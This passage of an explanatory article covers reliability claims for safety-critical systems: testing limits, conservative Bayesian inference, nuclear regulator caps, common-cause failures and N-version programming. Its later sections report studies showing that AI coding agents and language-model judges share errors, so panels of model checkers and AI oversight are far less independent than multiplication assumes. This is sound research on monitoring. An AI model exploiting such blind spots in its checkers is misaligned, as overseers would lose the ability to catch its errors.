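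They also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers test a program, repair each fault, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate from a curve fitted to the measurements. In one experiment, a program that failed on 98% of inputs early on failed on about 0.08% of them five repairs later. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. For the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

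Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. They set these systems aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. But the emergency pump, or a computer that shuts down a reactor, is closer to the exception because the plant rarely needs it. Testing can support a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, and perhaps one in ten thousand with a lot of money.

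Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They noted that usually nobody rigorously demonstrates that software in the most critical roles meets its requirement.

If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and the owner knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about a half, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. The same holds for tests. If the owner starts out thinking every failure probability equally likely, the chance of another n successes after the first n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). So a manufacturer who wants a good chance of a billion hours without a failure has to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once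 would still take over a century.

Self-driving cars need less evidence, but the amount is still hard to collect. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so by the 3/n shortcut a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95% confident of matching them. Showing that a car is ten times as safe would take three billion. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thinks the public would not accept even a car that safe, and they suggest a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers. The lower target would require 30 billion miles, and the developer would also have to decide whether each software update resets the count to zero.

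Aircraft software may still be reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it has run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But a regulator has to license an aircraft before it has that record. Even a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a failure would accumulate only 30 million hours. That supports a failure rate of one per ten million hours, a hundred times the target rate.

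Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and the safety record suggests they are right to. They can do this because engineers test the software and also examine how it was designed and built, which gives them reason to believe it contains few faults or none.

### Adding what engineers already believe

A regulator then has to decide how much weight to give such a belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a single claim about a probability and, like most experts, can't be certain of it. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a pump fails less than once in 10,000 demands. She hasn't said how bad the pump might be if she is wrong, so a cautious reviewer assumes that it would then always fail. He also assumes that if she is right, the pump is only just as good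 as she claims.

If her doubt is x and her claimed failure probability is y, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is therefore

x × 1 + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, this comes to 0.0101, or about one in 99. The engineer believes the system fails once in 10,000 times, but her statement supports only a claim about a hundred times weaker.

Suppose the owner wants to claim 0.001. The engineer can support this with a belief that the pump's failure probability is at most 0.0001 only if her doubt x is no more than 0.0009, so she has to be 99.91% confident. To clear the break-even value of 0.0015, she has to be 99.86% confident. Believing in an even lower failure probability doesn't help much. If she were 99% confident that the pump could never fail, the worst case would still be 0.01. The claim can't be lower than x, so an expert who wants to support one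 failure in a thousand must be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such judgements.

An engineer could fairly object that nobody installs a pump that always fails, and that the first test would expose it. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this objection by combining the expert's belief with the test results. The reviewer takes the part of the belief that the expert is willing to state, assigns the remaining doubt to whichever failure rates give the worst result given the tests the system has passed, and calculates the chance of failure.

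Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a program contains no faults, and the program then passes 1,000 tests. A program that always fails would not have passed the first test. A program that fails once in a million demands would probably pass them all, but it adds little risk. The worst possibility is a program that fails about once in 1,000 demands, because it is bad enough to matter and still has a 37% chance of passing. With the 5% doubt placed there, the chance of failure on the next demand is about

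0.05 × 0.37 × 0.001 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37)

or one in 53,000. Before the tests the worst case was one in 20, so a thousand tests have made an enormous difference. Without the engineers' belief, the same thousand tests would support only 0.003 at 95% confidence.

The improvement is smaller over a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. By the same worst-case reasoning, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is still about 3.6%, down from 5% before any testing. Most of the assurance over the longer period comes from the engineers' original 95%, so a reviewer should look hardest at the basis for that number. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a subjective probability. It ought to rest on engineers having checked the requirements, design and code, and on a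 written argument that other people have tried to refute.

They use this method to justify putting a system into service before anyone can show that it is reliable enough for its whole life. A new aircraft type may need a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, but the few aircraft in service in the first year might fly 100,000. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support that first year. Each year's experience then supports the next, when more aircraft are flying, in a process called bootstrapping.

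Bootstrapping resembles the time-at-risk argument, because the operator accepts less certainty for a while when exposure is small. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early customers face a greater risk. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the method if engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence, but not if they rely only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the early risk is always low enough to tolerate. That seems right if the 95% is right, but if the engineers have overestimated it, the first passengers face more risk than the engineers calculated.

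Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can't currently justify this kind of confidence in machine-learning components, whose inner workings are too opaque to examine. They recommend surrounding those components with simpler systems that engineers can check.

### The Sizewell B software

The Sizewell B power station was the first big test of these ideas in Britain. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on computers, while a separate secondary system is hard-wired. In 1991, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

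According to Littlewood and colleagues, the case needed a failure probability of 0.001 for the computers and 0.0001 for the hard-wired system, so the computers had the easier target despite being more complicated. Multiplying the two gives one in ten million, the figure the plant needed overall, but multiplying is valid only if the two systems don't tend to fail together. ONR says the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

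Testing time makes 0.001 a sensible choice. A test of the Sizewell B computers took about five minutes on average. To be 99% confident that the probability of failure is no higher than 0.001, the operator needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, or 16 days of continuous running. For 0.0001 it needs about 46,000 tests, or 160 days, and a single failure would mean starting again. The test equipment also had to produce each kind of emergency in proportion to how often it would occur in reality, and someone had to judge every result correctly.

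Even so, the inspectorate held in 1998 that no method of testing had yet proved good enough to settle a numerical claim about software, so the operator's case had to rest mostly on the quality of the engineering. For any computer-based safety system, it expected evidence that the engineers had followed international standards, that each feature could be traced to a requirement, and that independent teams had checked the finished program by analysing the code and by running it. The study group thought recent British experience had been very expensive, given the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted in the end.

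Engineers call this a multi-legged argument because it rests on several kinds of evidence that should not all fail for the same reason. British operators still use such arguments. EDF Energy (2024) describes an assessment with two independent parts. One part covers how the manufacturer built the system, and in the other the operator or its agent gathers further evidence from sources such as testing, maintenance records and previous use. A research report published by ONR also concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

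### ONR's limits on software claims

ONR limits the reliability an operator can claim for a computer-based system, however good the tests. The lowest failure probability an operator can claim for a single safety system is 0.0001. Without a robust justification, ONR accepts only about 0.3, or roughly one failure in every three emergencies. Between these limits, the claim depends on the system's class, which reflects its importance to nuclear safety, with class 1 the most important. The last column of the table applies the formula to the lowest claim in each row.

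| Computer-based system | Claim ONR would initially accept | Lowest claim with strong evidence | Failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust justification | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 460 |
| Class 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4,600 |
| Class 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 46,000 |

Operators don't have to run all these tests. ONR thinks the case for software should rest mainly on the quality of its engineering, with statistical testing in support. But the number of tests gives a sense of how strong the other evidence has to be when an operator claims 0.0001 without them. Engineers can run enough tests to meet less demanding targets. At Dungeness B, another British nuclear station, a control system passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which by the formula gives 98% confidence in a figure of about 0.01.

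A limit like this protects against mistakes that neither the operator nor the inspector can see. Littlewood and colleagues accept that programmers have probably written software that fails only once in a million demands, but nobody can show in advance that a particular program is that reliable. A calculation that used one in a million would make no allowance for faults the engineers had missed. The drawback is that an operator with excellent software sometimes has to pay for a back-up it doesn't need. ONR leaves room for a lower figure if software engineering improves, and its next major review of the guide is due in December 2026.

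According to the same guide, a figure means little without its confidence level. Operators usually put best estimates into the model that adds up a plant's overall risk, and ONR equates a best estimate with 50% confidence. An engineer needs about 7,000 tests without a failure to support 0.0001 at 50% confidence, and 46,000 at 99%. After 7,000 such tests, the engineer can report 0.0001 as a best estimate, but at 99% confidence the same tests support only about 0.00066, nearly seven times worse. In the pump example, 468 tests without a failure would give 50% confidence that the pump is better than the break-even value.

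### Operating records, people and experts

Most operators who want to defer a safety measure don't have thousands of tests, so they rely on operating records, standard figures for human error, and the opinions of experienced engineers.

A long record of successful operation is a large set of tests that nobody designed, so the formula and all its conditions apply to it. If the pump has started in each of the three emergencies in its thirty-year life, the record rules out very little, because a pump that fails half the time would have a one in eight chance of doing the same. Records from similar pumps elsewhere add data, but other plants may run them in cleaner water or maintain them better. Staff may also fail to report that a pump needed a second attempt to start.

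Littlewood and colleagues regard the success of earlier systems as fairly weak evidence that a new one will be reliable. That success might increase confidence in the people and methods that produced the earlier systems, but the new system will have features of its own and the methods will probably have changed. A supplier's failure-free record is therefore more useful for choosing between suppliers than for estimating the reliability of its next product.

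Human reliability estimation tries to predict how often people will make mistakes, as analysts do for pump failures using failure records. In a long-established method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, the analyst divides a task into steps, such as noticing an alarm, reading a gauge and closing the right valve. She looks up a basic error probability for each step in a table and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor lighting. She then allows for the chance that the operator or a colleague will catch the mistake, and combines the probabilities for all the steps.

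Suppose the table gives 0.003 for misreading a gauge, and the analyst multiplies it by five because the operator is under stress, which gives 0.015. A colleague then checks the reading. If he is equally likely to misread the gauge and reads it independently, the probability that both get it wrong is 0.015 × 0.015, or about 0.0002. But if he trusts the operator and agrees with a wrong reading half the time, the probability is 0.0075, more than thirty times higher. The analyst can't work out which assumption to use from either person's individual record. She has to judge how well two people check each other under stress, and that judgement affects the result more than the figure in the table does.

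This method works best for routine steps that people perform often, and much less well when people first have to work out what is wrong. Littlewood and colleagues say that human performance is hard to quantify meaningfully, particularly in tasks that depend on knowledge, and that the effect of good management is also hard to assess. Boeing's assumption about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault was an estimate about people who had to work out what was wrong under pressure.

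Simulators provide some evidence. If sixty crews all deal correctly with a simulated emergency, the 3/n shortcut supports an error probability below 5%. That is enough to support an operator's assumption of 10% but not one of 0.1%. The crews also know that they are in a simulator and that something is about to go wrong, whereas a real crew on a night shift gets no such warning.

When records and tables don't provide a reliability figure, people ask an expert to estimate it. An expert is well calibrated if she is right about as often as she says she is, for example on nine out of ten judgements she makes with 90% confidence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are overconfident on difficult questions and give ranges that are too narrow. Much of this research tested volunteers on general knowledge, so it may understate how well calibrated engineers are in their own field. But engineers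 who estimate very rare failures seldom find out that they were wrong.

The formula also applies to the expert. To support the claim of 0.001 in the earlier calculation, she had to be 99.91% confident, which allows about one mistake in 1,100 judgements. To be 95% sure that she is that reliable, the owner would need to see about 3,300 past judgements of the same kind, all correct. Nobody has such a record. An expert with a perfect record over a hundred judgements would be outstanding, but by the same shortcut her error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the owner has only her word, the worst-case failure probability is then at least 0.03, twenty times the break-even value.

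## Why combined safeguards fail together

An owner who cannot show that one pump fails less than once in a thousand demands may try to reach that reliability with two less reliable pumps. Three hundred tests without a failure would support a failure probability of 0.01 for each pump, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0001, well below the break-even value of 0.0015. Safety cases that rely on more than one safeguard often multiply failure probabilities like this, as the case for Sizewell B did with its two protection systems.

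The chance that both pumps fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first already has. The owner has used 0.01 for both numbers, which is correct only if the pumps are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to fail on a day when the first has failed than on any other day. But whatever stopped the first pump may also affect the second. Weed that has blocked one water intake has probably reached the intake next to it. A technician who put the wrong oil in one pump on Monday may have serviced the other on Tuesday.

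In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that these failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the job needs. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on the problem.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both pumps, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

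βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Their sum is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure the owner got by multiplying.

A hypothetical plant has two identical pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.01, and its owner wants to put off buying a back-up that works differently. The break-even value is again 0.0015.

| Beta | Chance that the second pump fails when the first has | Chance that both fail | Can the owner wait? |
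|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 5% | 6% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0011 | Yes |
| 20% | 21% | 0.0021 | No |
| 40% | 40% | 0.0040 | No |

The answer changes at a beta of about 14%. At a beta of 10%, common causes produce more than 90% of the double failures, so adding a third identical pump would lower the probability that all the pumps fail only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The simple model probably overestimates the failure probability for large groups of pumps, because it assumes that a common cause always disables all of them, and in practice one sometimes keeps working.

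Beta is hard to measure. Double failures are rare, so few plants have enough of them to count, and engineers often estimate beta from a checklist of how well the operator has separated the equipment. A reviewer could easily accept 10% from one engineer and 20% from another. Testing each pump separately provides no information about beta. The owner could test both pumps together, but would need about 2,020 joint tests without a double failure, as many as a single pump needed. A second pump makes the plant safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove a given failure probability.

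The assumption that safeguards fail independently is harder to justify when the claimed failure rate is lower. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of aircraft software.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Identical pumps share a design, so safeguards designed by different people ought to fail together less often. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some argued that each version could therefore be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions from hobbyists by mail order.

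Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a test as a failure if any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

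Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right outputs in 99% of tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs overlapped completely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one test. An operator who installed version 20 as a back-up for version 8 would have gained nothing, and could not have suspected this from the programmers' backgrounds.

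About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson blamed the faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

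Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other software, and said it didn't mean that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters nevertheless criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their mistakes independent, but it doesn't provide a value of beta for other systems.

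### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separately written programs could fail together. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong, and called it θ. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all the inputs the program will meet. Two separately written programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ², so the chance that both fail is the average of θ². This is always equal to

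(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the programs' individual failure probabilities. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even programs written by people who have never met therefore fail independently only in that case.

If 2% of inputs are hard and half of all programmers get each of them wrong, while everybody gets the other 98% right, an average program fails on 1% of inputs. Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%, but the programs actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is fifty times as often. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a beta of about 50%. Three programs that take a majority vote do no better than one, because on a hard input at least two of the three are wrong half the time.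 If more than half of programmers get the hard inputs wrong, voting makes the system worse.

Some demands are harder than others for physical equipment too. A pump that works reliably in a routine shutdown may fail in a flood, and so may the pump beside it.

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that this reduces the chance of their programs failing together. In the example, if a second method also made 2% of inputs hard, but a different 2%, the two programs would never fail together. The benefit depends on different inputs being hard for each method, so an operator who claims it has to explain why the inputs that are hard for the first method would not also be hard for the second.

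### What reviewers look for

A reviewer who doubts that two safeguards are independent looks for things they share. ONR's 2026 draft principles state that redundancy cannot protect against errors in design, software, manufacturing or maintenance, or against a large fire or flood. The chance of a common-cause failure limits the overall reliability, however many duplicates there are.

Shared supplies are the easiest to find, because an inspector can trace the cables and pipes. Under the draft, essential services such as electricity, water and compressed air should survive the faults they are needed for. For example, a diesel generator needed during floods should not be in the basement. Shared maintenance is harder to check, because the records may list two pumps as independent even though the same technician services both using the same faulty instructions. Shared suppliers can also be hard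 to spot, since two brands of valve may contain the same part.

Human actions can depend on each other in ways that drawings don't show. The draft tells operators to assess dependence between people, between a person and a system, and between one person's successive actions. Someone who has misunderstood a fault will probably take the second step based on the same misunderstanding. ONR also wants operators to exclude unrealistically low combined probabilities of human error from the analysis, such as the 0.0002 in the gauge example, which came from assuming that the colleague's check was independent.

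Shared assumptions may be the hardest to find, because everyone who wrote the safety case probably made them too. If engineers use the same estimate of the worst flood to set the heights of the flood wall and the pump platform, a higher flood defeats both. For the most important safety functions, ONR wants the main protection system to detect faults in more than one way, preferably by measuring different things, so that one wrong assumption about what a fault looks like is less likely to make the whole system miss it.

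Diversity is the main defence against these problems. ONR's existing principles (2014 edition, revised in 2020) list several forms of it, including different working principles, manufacturers, design teams and physical methods. These forms probably deserve different amounts of credit. Knight and Leveson's students were different design teams, but their mistakes still overlapped heavily. A hard-wired backup to a computer, as at Sizewell B, gives a stronger reason to expect different faults than a second computer programmed by another team.

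ONR's existing principles also generally bar an operator from claiming that common causes disable a system less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data could support for a simple system, and says that one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 may be more appropriate for a complex or novel one. It does not rule out a lower rate if an operator has an exceptionally strong case. If common causes prevent a system from being reliable enough, the operator should provide at least two independent safety measures.

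A cap like this stops an operator from claiming one in a billion by multiplying probabilities, but it does little about smaller exaggerations. The plant with two pumps claimed 0.0001, which is ten times worse than the general limit, so the cap would not affect it. Even the strictest of ONR's example figures, one in 1,000, would let the owner wait, because it is below the break-even value. The corresponding principle in the 2026 draft contains no figure, which leaves more to the inspector's judgement.

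### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, make N-version programming much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language, and 48 of these produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

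In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, nearly four times the 115 or so expected if the programs failed independently. For the students, the ratio was ten. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than one test in the million. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 415 times each on average, more often than the average single program. A group picked at random had roughly a one in three chance of having a shared flaw, even though all three programs would have passed their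 acceptance tests.

Researchers had paid little attention to whether separately generated programs fail on the same inputs. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), most studies of model-written code had examined its correctness, variety and quality, which do not reveal whether failures are shared.

### AI models that check other models

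Language models also check each other's work. A developer may have one model judge another's answers, or have a panel of models vote. The assumption is that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. On a second set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

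Models from different companies do not necessarily fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that their mistakes became more similar as their ability rose. A developer that chooses the best available models as its checkers may therefore be choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

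The overlap also distorts judges' scores. If a judge and the model it is grading make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A developer that uses a related model to measure a system's failure rate may therefore underestimate it, even before multiplying the failure rates of safeguards together.

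Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

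The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

These items are harder to judge than most, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree and counted a model as wrong when it differed from the majority of the 100 people. Some of the overlap could therefore come from ambiguous questions. But accounting for how much people disagreed about each item explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the models seem to find many of the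 same items hard, and these are often not the ones people disagree about.

Other studies give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on the main test, and 2.9 on a dataset of human preferences about safety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

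### One training source, several checks

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and developers sometimes train one model on the output of another. The studies don't show how much of the overlap comes from this, but it is a plausible common cause, like a shared textbook among Knight and Leveson's students. If a subject is missing from the text, or most of the text is wrong about it, several models may well make the same error, and adding another model with the same gap to the panel helps very little.

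Suppose a developer has two models that each miss one dangerous output in a hundred, and claims that both will miss the same one only once in ten thousand. If each model misses with probability p and their misses have correlation φ, the chance that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p). At Kohli's 0.39, that is about one in 250, forty times the claimed figure. For small failure probabilities, the correlation has almost the same effect as beta, so the result nearly matches the last row of the pump table.

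The 0.39 correlation is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of items and the correlation may differ for models that miss one case in a hundred. It could be lower if the remaining misses were mostly random, or higher if they were mostly cases that are hard for every model. A developer who multiplies the two figures assumes that the correlation is zero, which none of these studies supports.

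Checks that work differently should share fewer faults. Bloomfield and Rushby would even let the first system guarding an AI component use AI itself, provided that simpler or different systems guard that system. A human reviewer also has a different background from a model, but she is less independent if she sees only the cases the model has flagged or knows its verdict before giving her own.

A developer can also measure the overlap directly by running both checks on the same dangerous outputs and counting those that both miss. By the 3/n shortcut, it would need about 30,000 representative cases, with none getting past both checks, to support the combined miss rate of one in ten thousand that it got by multiplying.

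## How reviewers test whether an estimate is conservative

Reviewers rarely run thousands of pump tests or model checks themselves. They have to judge whether the truth is likely to be worse than someone else's estimate. ONR tells its inspectors to sample a safety case in proportion to the risk, so they don't check every line. The break-even failure probability helps them choose what to sample, because it shows how large an error in the estimate would have to be to change the decision.

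The emergency pump owner's estimate is 0.001, and the break-even value is about 0.0015. He decided against buying a second pump because its £1.35 million benefit is less than its £2 million price, so any change that raises the benefit to £2 million would overturn his decision.

### Checking the numbers

A reviewer starts by asking the owner for the document behind each input, then follows the references back until she reaches a measurement or somebody's opinion. Suppose the 0.001 comes from a supplier's handbook, and the supplier got it from four failures in 4,000 starts at other plants. She asks for the logs and finds that the supplier didn't count three occasions when a pump started only on the second attempt. Including them gives seven failures in 4,000 starts, or 0.00175, so the owner has to buy the second pump. If she finds no source, the figure may still be right, but the owner can't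 call it conservative.

Next she recalculates the result independently from the plant's drawings and test schedule, because someone who follows the operator's spreadsheet tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose another plant has two pumps, and hidden faults leave each of them broken 3.5% of the time on average. Its owner multiplies the two probabilities and gets 0.0012, which is below the break-even value. Even if the pumps have no common causes of failure, this is too low when technicians test both on the same day, because the chance of a hidden fault then rises in both pumps together and is highest just before the next test. Averaged over the interval between tests, the chance that both are broken is λ²T²/3, but the owner's method gives λ²T²/4. The correct figure is a third higher, about 0.0016, and his case fails. If the technicians tested the pumps half an interval apart, the figure would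 fall to about 0.0010.

She then varies the inputs. HSE expects operators to do this themselves, but an operator who changes one input at a time can miss a combination that matters. Suppose the first owner's figures for the failure probability, the number of emergencies and the cost of an accident should each be a fifth higher. Correcting any one of them raises the benefit from £1.35 million to £1.62 million, still less than the price of the pump. Correcting all three raises it to £2.33 million. It is fair to change all three if they are likely to be wrong together. For example, a hard winter could both cause more emergencies and freeze the pump's inlet. The case fails if a combination she finds plausible crosses the break-even point.

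The reviewer also asks for a range around the estimate. Four failures in 4,000 starts give a best estimate of 0.001 failures per start, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.0003 to 0.0023. The break-even value lies inside that interval. If she begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, there is about a 30% chance that the pump is worse than the break-even value. A conservative estimate from the same record would be the top of the interval, about 0.0023.

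Uncertainty about an estimate can overturn the case even when nobody disputes the best estimate. Suppose an engineer gives 0.001 as her best estimate and thinks the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower. She sees a 5% chance that her estimate is at least ten times too low and a 5% chance that it is at least ten times too high. The possibility of 0.01 raises the average far more than the possibility of 0.0001 lowers it. If her beliefs follow a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale of multiples, the average is about 0.0027. The expected harm depends on the average, so the second pump is worth about £3.6 million, and the owner has to buy it.

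### Doubt about whether the model is complete

All of this concerns numbers that the operator has written down. An analyst can be unsure of a number in the model, such as the pump's failure probability (input uncertainty), and also unsure whether the model includes every way the accident could happen (model incompleteness).

To look for missing accident paths, the reviewer asks for a list of every event the operator considered, with the reason for each rejection. She compares the list with those from other plants and with accident reports, and walks round the site. ONR expects operators to consider all foreseeable risks within their control in every permitted operating state, so a list that covers only normal running is incomplete. It also expects them to check whether a safety measure could create a new risk, for example by starting when it isn't needed.

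Suppose the owner's model has one emergency every ten years and a pump that fails once in a thousand demands, which gives one accident in 10,000 years. The model leaves out a flood that comes once in 2,000 years, causes an emergency and drowns the pump. The true accident frequency is six in 10,000 years. Even a cautious failure probability of 0.003 for the pump would have given only three in 10,000 years, half the true figure.

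A margin on the pump's failure probability doesn't account for the flood, because it multiplies only what is already in the model. Even with a perfect pump, the flood would cause an accident once in 2,000 years. A large enough margin might happen to cover the flood risk, but nobody could tell from the uncertainty about the pump whether it did. The margin could also lead the owner to add a second pump beside the first, which the flood would disable too.

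A reviewer can estimate an upper limit for each accident path the operator rejected and add the limits together. If the model's total is one accident in 100,000 years, and the analysts dropped forty paths that could each contribute as much as one in a million years, those paths could add four in 100,000 years, four times the model's total. The safety case fails if the rejected paths could raise the estimate enough to change the decision. This check can't measure paths that nobody has thought of. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the argument was about cracked tubes while acid was corroding the reactor's lid.

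She then compares the estimate with experience at similar sites. Serious accidents are usually too rare to count, so she counts the lesser events that the model also predicts. If forty similar plants have run for ten years, the owner's figure of one emergency a decade predicts about forty emergencies. If the records show seventy, chance is not a plausible explanation, and at that rate the second pump is worth £2.36 million. A single pump failure among forty emergencies would also weaken the case, because with a failure probability of 0.001 the chance of seeing one is only about 4%. Forty successes would prove little, because they rule out only failure probabilities above about 0.07.

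Incidents at other sites can also reveal a path that nobody had modelled. ONR applies this idea when a company builds several reactors to the same design. The operator can use the previous plant as a template and usually doesn't have to reopen old arguments, but it must account for lessons from running that plant and for differences between the sites.

### Compensating measures and expiry dates

An operator who wants to defer a permanent measure often promises temporary ones, such as extra patrols or a portable pump. The reviewer checks the delivery note and the training records, watches a drill, and recalculates the risk, leaving out any measure she hasn't seen work. Suppose the installed pump is worn and fails three times in a thousand, and the owner claims that a portable pump would take over successfully in seven out of ten of those failures. That lowers the failure probability from 0.003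 to 0.0009. If the drill shows that the crew needs two hours to connect the portable pump and the plant needs it within one, the figure goes back to 0.003, twice the break-even value.

Temporary measures are often worth having. ONR notes that an operator can sometimes install a simple one quickly while it works on a more complete solution, so a reviewer can also ask why the owner hasn't offered a temporary measure.

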